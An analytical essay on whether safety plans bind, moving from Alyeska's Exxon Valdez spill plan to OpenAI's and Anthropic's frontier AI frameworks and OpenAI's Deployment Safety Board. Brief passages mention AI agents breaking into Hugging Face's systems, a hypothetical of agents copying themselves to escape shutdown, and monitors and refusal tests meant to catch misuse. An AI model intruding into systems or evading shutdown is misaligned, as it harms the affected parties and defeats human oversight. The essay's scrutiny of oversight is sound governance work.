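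Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, offer a theory of how a document could reduce safety. They note that plans, assessments and other "written safety artefacts" serve several purposes, some of them symbolic. One purpose is to get work past an organisational obstacle, such as a contract that forbids it to start without a plan. A document that no longer reflects how the work is done can still remove the obstacle. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

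In 1976 Alaska's pipeline coordinator told Alyeska that no oil would flow until he had approved its spill plan. This gave the state leverage until the plan was approved. With oil due to flow within weeks, federal and state officials approved the plan in June 1977, although several reviewers still had serious objections. A week later a state official complained that Alyeska had manoeuvred the government into accepting "a shoddy piece of work". Without an approved plan, the government would have had to either delay the pipeline or say openly that nobody could clean up a large spill.

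Documents can also take up attention. Risk & Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management*, an article from the London School of Economics, asks when people who keep risk registers become distracted by how others might later use the registers as evidence. It poses this as a research question and doesn't claim to have measured the effect.

There is some evidence that the Alaskan plan did harm. Skinner and Reilly wrote that the various spill plans "arguably served to reinforce a dangerous complacency". Alyeska originally had staff who dealt only with spills, but in the early 1980s it gave their work to terminal employees who had other duties. The plan may have made this cut easier to justify, although cost alone was probably a sufficient reason.

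### Five checks for a plan

The cases suggest five questions that an outsider can ask about any safety plan.

Outsiders can ask whether anyone has exercised a plan at the scale it claims to handle. Before approving a revised plan in 1987, Alaska required Alyeska to pass an unannounced drill, but almost three weeks beforehand the terminal superintendent was writing to a state official about the best time to hold it. The crew practised on floating oranges instead of oil. A state reviewer passed them by a narrow margin and asked for another drill with an approved oil substitute, which would drift in wind and current more like real oil. Another official, who had noticed that Alyeska spent at least a week getting its equipment working before an earlier drill, wanted the next one held at 10 p.m. on 2 January. A drill is most useful as evidence if the organisation could have failed it and somebody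 publishes the result either way.

**Do the resources exist?** In December 1977 a state inspector compared the equipment list in Alyeska's terminal plan with what was there. Of 170 items, 137 were broken or missing. He had already found that Alyeska had committed the same 11,000 feet of boom to three uses. A former terminal manager told the Alaska Oil Spill Commission that the company had five large booms to show an inspector, but kept two for drills and had never used the other three. So it isn't enough for an outsider to see that the equipment has been bought, because somebody also has to try using it, preferably all at once.

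**Does it rest on a relevant precedent?** After the spill a Coast Guard admiral said, "That's impossible, we have the perfect system." According to *EVOS A Report to the President*, more than 8,700 oil shipments had passed through the sound without serious incident. This sounds like overwhelming evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. If each trip has a probability *p* of a serious accident, and trips are independent, then

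P(no accident in 8,700 trips) = (1 − *p*)^8,700

This stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 1 in 2,900. Tankers were making roughly 740 trips a year, so even a clean record was compatible with an average of one serious accident every four years. Alyeska had told the state to expect a 200,000-barrel spill once in 241 years, and the record in the sound was far too short to confirm that. The Coast Guard had also become less vigilant since the early years, so the early trips were a poor guide to later ones. None of the trips was evidence about the clean-up, because nobody had attempted one at that scale in the sound. The 30 years of Nimrod flights were similarly weak evidence about a particular duct.

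Outsiders can check whether a plan describes what happens if it fails. Alyeska's scenarios included no storms, broken equipment or arguments between agencies. Clarke accepts that nobody could have done anything in a true worst case in the sound. If the plan had admitted this, the public could have argued about whether to allow the tankers or spend more on preventing accidents. An organisation that states the conditions under which its plan stops working gives critics something to use against it, so this admission is reasonably good evidence of seriousness.

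**Who is its audience?** The people who carry out a plan need working phone numbers and a list of who does what, while a regulator deciding on a permit needs to see that the plan covers every required topic. Skinner and Reilly found that Alyeska's plan ranked the sensitive habitats and calculated how much boom each one needed, but gave no clear guidance on the people, equipment or time needed to deploy it. This is the weakest of the five checks, because almost every serious plan also has to satisfy a regulator. It is mainly useful for deciding how strictly to apply the other four.

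Suppose an AI developer says it can shut down any group of misbehaving AI agents within minutes. An outsider could ask how many agents it has ever stopped at once, whether the staff who would shut them down are on duty at night, and what it would do if some of the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere.

### What planning leaves behind

The best argument for imperfect plans is that writing and practising them can build skills that help in a disaster nobody predicted. People from different agencies meet, staff learn to use equipment, and they find faults such as a broken radio. Clarke doesn't deny this. According to Guillén, Clarke's book reviews several disasters that realistic planning made less severe. Clarke also praises the simulator training of pilots and nuclear operators, who practise for emergencies that most of them will never face.

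Some people responded well to the spill without a plan. Under Alyeska's small scenario, booms would have protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours. After the real spill, no major organisation moved to protect it for several days. Local fishers asked Exxon and then the state for help and got none, so they pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay. But they knew the water and had their own boats, so this is better evidence that existing capacity helps than that preparation is unnecessary.

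Between 1977 and 1987, Alyeska's oil spill plan improved while its capacity to respond to spills declined. State reviewers got the company to add more detailed scenarios, better equipment lists and revised training sections to the plan. Over the same period, the company gave up its dedicated spill team, and state inspectors complained of worn-out equipment. The number of recorded spills at the terminal also fell. The former terminal manager thought it fell because many spills went unrecorded, as employees with other jobs were reluctant to stop loading a tanker to deal with them.

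Two weeks after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, Alaska's governor ordered Alyeska to build a system that could handle a spill of that size, and gave it 38 days. The order required at least 12 responders on duty around the clock, equipment able to recover 10,000 barrels a day, a two-hour response time, and two escort vessels for every loaded tanker (City of Valdez, 2020). An inspector can check each of these when there is no spill. People still disagreed about how much equipment was enough. In PWSRCAC's *How Alaskans reimagined oil spill prevention and response*, a former BP attorney recalls that the fishing fleet wanted ten times as much and the industry wanted half.

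Even this system has limits that a reader can work out. Collecting a spill of 10 million gallons, or about 238,000 barrels, would take 24 days at 10,000 barrels a day. When the storm arrived on the third day in 1989, equipment running at that rate from the start would have recovered about 13% of the oil. The escorts may therefore matter more than the skimmers, because they can stop a tanker from hitting the reef.

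Reforms after a disaster deserve the same scrutiny as the plans that failed. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that "lessons learned" reports are often fantasy documents, written to prove that somebody in authority has done something. The governor's order did more than that, because it put crews and escort vessels on the water and Alyeska risked having its terminal shut down if it didn't comply.

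## OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks: do they bind?

Most frontier safety frameworks have much less force than the order Alaska's governor gave Alyeska. The developer writes the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed one, judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, and can rewrite the framework. A framework binds a developer if following it would sometimes require something costly, such as stopping a training run, and if somebody could tell when the developer didn't do it.

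OpenAI's framework had its hardest test so far in August and September 2026, when a model reached the highest capability level before the framework included safeguards for that level. Anthropic had dropped its central promise to pause about six months earlier.

### From thresholds to safeguards at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. High capabilities make existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical ones create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

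In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

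A High model needs safeguards before release and security controls while OpenAI is developing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests before running them, and staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer study, such as testing by human experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could happen and how well each safeguard works. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

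The group's review authority is therefore quite limited. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee, appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse a decision afterwards. The framework is at least clear about who is responsible, which Alyeska's plan was not.

The standard for safeguards is much less clear. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, called the High standard "super vague" and pointed out that the same words would fit any level of danger. OpenAI gives several pages of example safeguards but says the list is not definitive. It also tells its staff to choose a measure and a passing level for each safeguard. That would answer much of the criticism if OpenAI published the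 passing levels before running the tests, but the framework doesn't require it to.

### The level with no safeguards

OpenAI's framework points to pages of security practices and safeguards for High cyber capability. For Critical capability, its only instruction for OpenAI itself is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

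In April 2025 nobody knew what a Critical model would look like, so detailed safeguards written then might have been a fantasy document. A halt is a sensible default when the safeguards don't exist yet, because the company can't continue development without them and so has a reason to write them early. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) already allowed further development of a model only if its risk score was "high" or lower once safeguards were in place.

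The argument depends on OpenAI actually carrying out the halt, though, and the checks for plans gave little reason to be confident that it would. OpenAI had not published any exercise in which it stopped a major training run because of a threshold. The 2025 change log includes an entry to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is probably better than a drill at showing that a safeguard fails, but it can't show whether a chief executive would stop an expensive training run.

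### What happened when Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the model's weights, and paused the Astra work that didn't yet meet them.

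OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitors now had to watch all use of Astra with tools. If a monitor raised a top-priority alert and staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

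OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical and described the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release and released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading it did not, because smaller-scale work on Astra continued under the new controls, and the large run for future versions of Astra restarted four days before OpenAI published its account of what a Critical model requires. OpenAI could reply that the rule applies only to a model it has found to be Critical, and that it didn't find Astra to be Critical until 1 September. But another clause calls for extra safeguards on models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and by 7 August Astra was at least close to that.

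On a looser reading, OpenAI specified a Critical standard on 7 August when it listed the new controls, and work that met those controls could continue. The framework doesn't say where OpenAI has to specify the standard, how detailed it must be, or whether anyone outside the company must see it, so a short list in a blog post may satisfy the wording. But on this reading the rule could rarely stop development for long, because the company that wants to continue also decides when the standard is good enough.

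Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, takes a view close to the strict one. It argues that OpenAI's measures for Astra were "improvised at the moment of need". That seems right about the document, but it doesn't mean the measures were bad, and some of them sound demanding. The 30-minute rule is more specific than almost anything in the framework, and a company that only wanted to look safe would probably avoid a 20% monitoring overhead.

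It is harder to say how much the framework contributed to this. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and the two-week training pause was at least partly a response to that. The best evidence that the framework had an effect is the pause announced on 7 August, which OpenAI tied to the Critical threshold and ordered within about a day of deciding that it couldn't rule Critical out. This suggests that OpenAI was using the framework, although it might have paused the same work anyway so soon after the break-in.

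OpenAI also used a weak precedent. In the same announcement, it pointed to June 2025, when it had strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology, and said it was "applying the same principle here". But by OpenAI's own definition, a Critical capability has no ready precedent. A successful move to High is some evidence that the company can organise extra testing in time, but little evidence that the resulting safeguards would work for a Critical model, just as a utility's record with storms was little evidence that it could handle a meltdown.

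### The revision that OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The rewrite was not finished when OpenAI designated Astra. In September, Not For Private Gain noted that the framework was 17 months old, although OpenAI had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. The framework still described the company as it was before its 2025 restructuring. OpenAI may have done the yearly review and decided to change nothing, since the clause only commits it to "potentially update" the text.

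OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised version since then. The closest document is its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November. It describes three stages (research, internal use and release), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In the post, OpenAI also says that it has introduced safety cases and now trains frontier models without live internet access.

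Some of this would make a stronger framework than the old one. For example, an inspector could check compliance with "No live internet access" in an afternoon. But the post is weaker than the 2025 framework on the role of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI now says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas under the framework the group assesses every covered release. This could just be loose drafting in a blog post, but outsiders can't tell which wording OpenAI's staff follow, which is a good reason to want a revised framework.

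It is also unclear who does the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Like Alyeska's spill plan, a framework that assigns tests and reports to staff depends on those staff existing. Outsiders could settle the question fairly easily if OpenAI published who is responsible for each step.

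### A second framework, for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both Californian and EU rules. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) makes developers disclose how they manage risk. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation that EU officials can review, according to CIO Dive.

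When OpenAI announced the new framework, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the "foundation" of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Not For Private Gain calls the new framework "watered-down". The two frameworks compare as follows.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
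| Stopping development | "halt further development" at Critical until a standard exists | no halt rule; a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development" |
| Outside testing | if OpenAI thinks it is warranted, "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | judges thresholds and safeguards, then advises leadership | its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk |
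| Use inside OpenAI | covers significant internal-only agents | mainly released models, internal use "in some cases" |
| Changes | review at least once a year | assessment at least every 12 months; material changes published within 30 days |

The biggest loss in the new framework is the halt rule. The top cyber tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but reaching that tier doesn't trigger any particular safeguard or pause. Instead, OpenAI promises to reduce risks to "acceptable levels" and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is higher, but it doesn't say what level of risk would be unacceptable.

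The critics' other complaints are weaker. Not For Private Gain says the old framework required OpenAI to work with outside testers, while the new one only allows it. But that requirement applied only if OpenAI decided that a release warranted outside testing and such testing was available, so OpenAI could have released a model without it under either document. The advisory group also keeps much of its role, because the new framework refers readers to the old one's appendix on who decides what.

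The new framework is stronger in a few respects. It covers much smaller disasters and adds loss of human control over a model as a separate category. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must also write down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". Alyeska's plan had no such requirement. The requirement would be much more useful if OpenAI published those conditions for each model.

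So the two frameworks overlap only partly, and each could cover a case that the other misses. A model that caused 200 deaths would fall below the harm threshold in the Preparedness Framework but above the one in the newer framework. If OpenAI used a dangerous model only internally, the Preparedness Framework might be the only one of the two to cover it.

The more important difference may be in the penalties for noncompliance. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53, and Not For Private Gain says that failing to comply with it exposes the company to penalties. Breaking the Preparedness Framework doesn't seem to carry such a penalty, at least directly. If that is right, OpenAI's most demanding promise is in the document it can break with less risk of a penalty. A lawyer might argue that the newer framework incorporates parts of the older one by reference,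 but the reference covers the appendix on decision-making, not the halt rule.

OpenAI may not have split the documents to escape its promises. If a law punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, any careful company will put less into the framework the law enforces. A company with excellent safety practices and cautious lawyers might write the same two documents. The split is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's seriousness and stronger evidence about the law, which seems to reward developers for promising less. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting some minimum content themselves, such as what a developer must do when a model reaches the top tier.

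Even so, an official could enforce some of the newer framework, such as the requirement to publish changes within 30 days, because it is easy to check whether OpenAI met the deadline. Judgments about whether a risk was acceptable would be harder to enforce, since OpenAI could dispute them for years.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its central promise was that if the company's safeguards fell behind what its models' capabilities required, it would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

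The reasoning behind a condition like this is that if one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the most capable models will soon come from less careful companies, and the developer that stopped will have less influence over how the industry behaves. But a company well ahead of the others can use a pause to work on safeguards and still be first.

This argument has some force, but in a close race no developer has a significant lead, so none of them would have to pause, even if all of them thought a pause was needed. The pressure to cut corners is also highest when the race is closest, so the promise no longer binds when outsiders would most like to rely on it.

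Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason for caution about their grades. But anyone can check whether a company removed a promise by comparing two versions of its policy.

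The charge fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. The halt rule is still in the Preparedness Framework, although it is missing from the newer document. OpenAI does have its own clause about competitors, which lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that OpenAI had used the clause, whereas a private judgement that a company lacks a significant lead could pass unnoticed.

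#### Is a weaker promise more informative?

One defence of Anthropic's change is that outsiders learn more from a modest promise a company will keep than from a strong one it will break. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer faces 100 situations in which its safeguards are inadequate. A strong promise requires it to pause in all 100, but because competition is fierce, it pauses in only 30. A weaker promise requires it to pause only when it has a large lead, which is true in 20 of the situations, and it pauses in 18 of those.

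| | Strong promise | Weaker promise |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses an outsider would expect from the text | 100 | 20 |
| Actual pauses | 30 | 18 |
| Share of promised pauses that happen | 30% | 90% |

The weaker promise is a much better guide to what the developer will do. A government that relied on the strong promise would be badly wrong 70 times, and might put off passing a law because it thought the companies were already dealing with the problem. But in this example the strong promise still leads to more pauses, because a company that breaks it has to explain itself to its staff and critics, and sometimes stopping will be easier. The defence shows only that the weaker promise is more informative, not that it does more to reduce risk.

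It also assumes that outsiders can see when the promise applies. If only the developer knows whether it has a significant lead, an outsider who sees no pause can't tell whether the developer kept its promise, so the weaker promise isn't very informative either.

OpenAI's handling of Astra supports part of the defence. OpenAI had made a strong promise to halt further development, but it paused only the work that didn't meet its new controls and continued the rest. A more modest clause could have described that accurately in advance. But the strong wording allowed Not For Private Gain to point to a gap between the promise and the conduct. The wording of the Frontier Governance Framework would have given it much less to point to. On balance, the best promise is probably a moderate one with a public trigger. For instance, a developer could promise to suspend all tool use by a model on the day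 it can't rule out a top-level capability, and to list what it needs before resuming.

### Features that an outsider can check

A threshold is more useful if people who disagree about the company would still agree on whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's Critical threshold only partly meets this standard. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have been exposed to the answers. It built a new test from 20 recent flaws and also asked experts to try the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where Astra found unknown flaws and chained them into attacks. Whether this amounts to the "many" critical systems in the threshold is a matter of judgement. To its credit, OpenAI made the less convenient judgement, but the threshold is vague enough that it could have made the other one.

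The same goes for safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, a big improvement on the 59% refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the September post doesn't say what score would have been too low, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% was a pass. The figure would be much better evidence if OpenAI had set a passing score of, say, 90% in the framework a year earlier, because a company with weak safeguards can still report an improvement but might miss a score it committed to before the test.

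Outsiders can easily read who is supposed to decide on a release, but it is hard for them to check how the decision was made. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides. The post declaring Astra's safeguards sufficient doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't tell from it what the group recommended or whether leadership agreed. One published sentence on each of those points would help them more than another page on the group's duties.

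The timing and direction of changes to a framework may be the most useful feature to examine, because old versions are hard to hide. A developer that strengthens a rule, or writes the missing part of one, while the threshold is still far off is taking on a burden it could have put off. A developer that loosens a rule just before the rule would stop it deserves suspicion, even if its reasons are good. OpenAI's case falls between these. It tightened its controls in August, but only after a break-in and a worrying test result, and it put the new standards in blog posts instead of the framework. An outsider could look for the next test of this kind in the Preparedness Framework's third category, AI research itself, where the Critical level still has no safeguards beyond the instruction to halt.

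## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board: reviews that were skipped or contested

Outsiders can often find out who is supposed to review a model, but seldom whether the review took place. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, is a partial exception because former OpenAI staff and directors talked to reporters about it, and some later gave evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission.

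Accounts of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB) describe three episodes. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the nonprofit's directors that the DSB had approved some GPT-4 features, and one director asked to see the documents. Altman also told a senior colleague that a later model didn't need DSB review.

### What the DSB was supposed to approve

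OpenAI and Microsoft both described the DSB to the British government for its AI Safety Summit in 2023. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". On paper, Microsoft therefore needed the joint board's approval before it could put a sufficiently capable model into its own products. The DSB oversaw only deployment, not which models to train. GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review.

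Microsoft dated the process to 2021. For each review, staff at the two companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and outside evaluations where they thought these appropriate. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. Its description of the DSB was a little weaker than OpenAI's. It said only that crossing a threshold would "trigger" a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and a company can ignore the result of a review unless it needs approval.

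Neither company named the DSB's members or gave the threshold in its description. The companies also didn't explain what would happen if one of them went ahead without approval, whether a small test on real users counted as deployment, or whether a new version of an approved model needed a fresh review. An outsider who read both statements in 2023 would have learned that a review process existed, but very little about whether anyone could bypass it.

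### The test in India

The India test first came to light through reports of the Bing chatbot's behavior, not through the DSB. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched the chatbot, users complained that it behaved in unsettling ways, and Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had done the same to a user in India months before. According to Semafor, Microsoft had not initially disclosed the test. It then confirmed the test in a statement, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, that described a chat feature "based on earlier models".

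Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and had just resigned, made the claim about a missed review in June 2024. He said in a New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed the Bing version tested in India in 2022 contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had been told that Microsoft didn't have the DSB's approval. By his account, the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

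Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. This appears to conflict with Microsoft's 2023 statement, which dated the DSB's process to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models it had reviewed, but Microsoft may only have used different names for the same body.

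Most outsiders would have found it hard to tell which account was right. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, that Microsoft denied it, and that the charges felt thin. That was a fair reading at the time, because Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him, whereas Microsoft could know which model it had tested. Platformer also pointed out that agreements with OpenAI stopped former employees from saying more, so the lack of detail was weaker evidence against them than it looked.

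Microsoft later dropped its denial. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the DSB's clearance. Madhyamam adds that Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. This confirms which model Microsoft used, but not that it lacked approval.

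Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB evaluated it (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). So there is now good evidence that the model was GPT-4 and that the review hadn't happened. The evidence that the DSB then did nothing is weaker. It comes mainly from Kokotajlo, although Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

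#### Did it matter?

Campbell objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to know that people were reliably following its safety processes. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk.

Someone at Microsoft could answer that a small test is a sensible way to find problems before a big launch. OpenAI similarly wrote in its 2023 statement that there are limits to what anyone can learn in a lab. If a model is weak enough to be harmless, a full joint review of a limited trial might be clutter.

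This is a reasonable argument for exempting small trials, but the companies could have written that exemption in advance, with a limit on the number of users. Then the DSB would have known about the test and could have asked for the results. If a company decides case by case that a model is too harmless to need a review, it makes the judgement that the reviewers were there to make. It will sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes will do more harm as models become more capable.

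The test also seems to have found a real problem. The chatbot behaved strangely with users in India, and users elsewhere saw similar behaviour after the launch. Microsoft may have fixed some of what it found, and the tested and launched versions were not identical. But if Kokotajlo is right about how the DSB learned of the test, it had evidence of a fault before the launch and didn't act on it.

### The features Toner asked about

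In the second episode, also reported by The New Yorker, Altman told the nonprofit's board that the DSB had approved a set of features for GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for the documentation and found that some of the features did not have approval.

This could have been an honest mistake. If a model's features are reviewed separately, a chief executive could hear that one has passed and assume that they all have. The account also comes from press reporting about a boardroom dispute in which the directors later fired Altman, so it probably reflects the directors' view of him.

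Toner's sworn testimony, as described in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), was more general. She said no single cause had led the board to remove Altman in November 2023, and described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

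An outsider can learn something from the episode without settling that argument. Toner could compare what Altman had said with the DSB's records, and that check works whether the chief executive is lying, careless or misinformed. It takes little effort, but it depends on the reviewers keeping records and on a director thinking to ask for them.

Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, didn't know to ask about the India test. According to Madhyamam, Altman did not mention it at a board meeting, and she heard about it informally afterwards. Madhyamam also says that Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time, which would excuse Altman's silence if he still didn't know about it when the board met. But someone at OpenAI had advised against the test, so at least some staff knew that Microsoft was planning one.

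McCauley's recorded testimony helps explain why this worried her. She said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the Piedmont Exedra reported. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

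The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably didn't break any rule about the DSB. OpenAI later said that GPT-4 was the first eligible deployment, which implies that ChatGPT fell below the threshold. The directors could therefore be surprised by a release even when nobody had skipped a required review.

### GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave the most direct evidence about the DSB in a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered no.

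Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. She testified that Kwon's account did not match what Altman had told her. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

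Musk's lawyers gave a different account of the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. The day after the court saw Murati's deposition, one of them, Steven Molo, questioned David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that, assuming this was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

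The two accounts agree about Altman's statement but disagree about the review. Murati's is much better evidence about the review. She testified under oath about something she had done herself, and she had no obvious reason to invent a review that made OpenAI look better. Molo was putting a premise to an expert witness, which isn't evidence that the premise is true. Both could be partly right if, for instance, OpenAI gave some customers the model before the DSB had finished. But on the available testimony, GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB, and the claim that OpenAI released it without any safety review is probably wrong.

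It is less certain that Altman lied. Murati's evidence shows that Altman and Kwon told her different things, but Altman could have misremembered a conversation with a lawyer, or turned "it may not need a full review" into "it doesn't need one". Murati, who had worked closely with him, clearly didn't believe him. When asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she answered "not always" after a long pause (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

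Closing arguments were due on 14 May, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's charitable mission and its move to a for-profit structure, so a verdict for either side would not by itself settle what Altman told Murati about the DSB.

#### How far to trust the witnesses

Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and his lawyers chose which evidence to put before the jury. Murati also has a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. Campbell left OpenAI after it decided to dissolve her team. Testimony selected this way probably makes OpenAI look worse than a random sample of its reviews would.

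Campbell and Murati also said things that helped OpenAI, which makes them more believable. Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. TechCrunch reported that she also conceded that building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI's stated aim, would probably take a great deal of money, which supports OpenAI's explanation for becoming more commercial. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". She had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify firing him because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

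### When a review can be skipped

The DSB had authority over both companies on paper, but Microsoft could start a test without it, and GPT-4 Turbo might have been released without a review if Murati had accepted what Altman told her. An outsider should therefore ask what mechanism stops a release when the review is missing. For example, the release system could prevent engineers from making a model available to users until the reviewers have entered their approval. Without such a mechanism, a review depends on busy people remembering it and being willing to argue for it.

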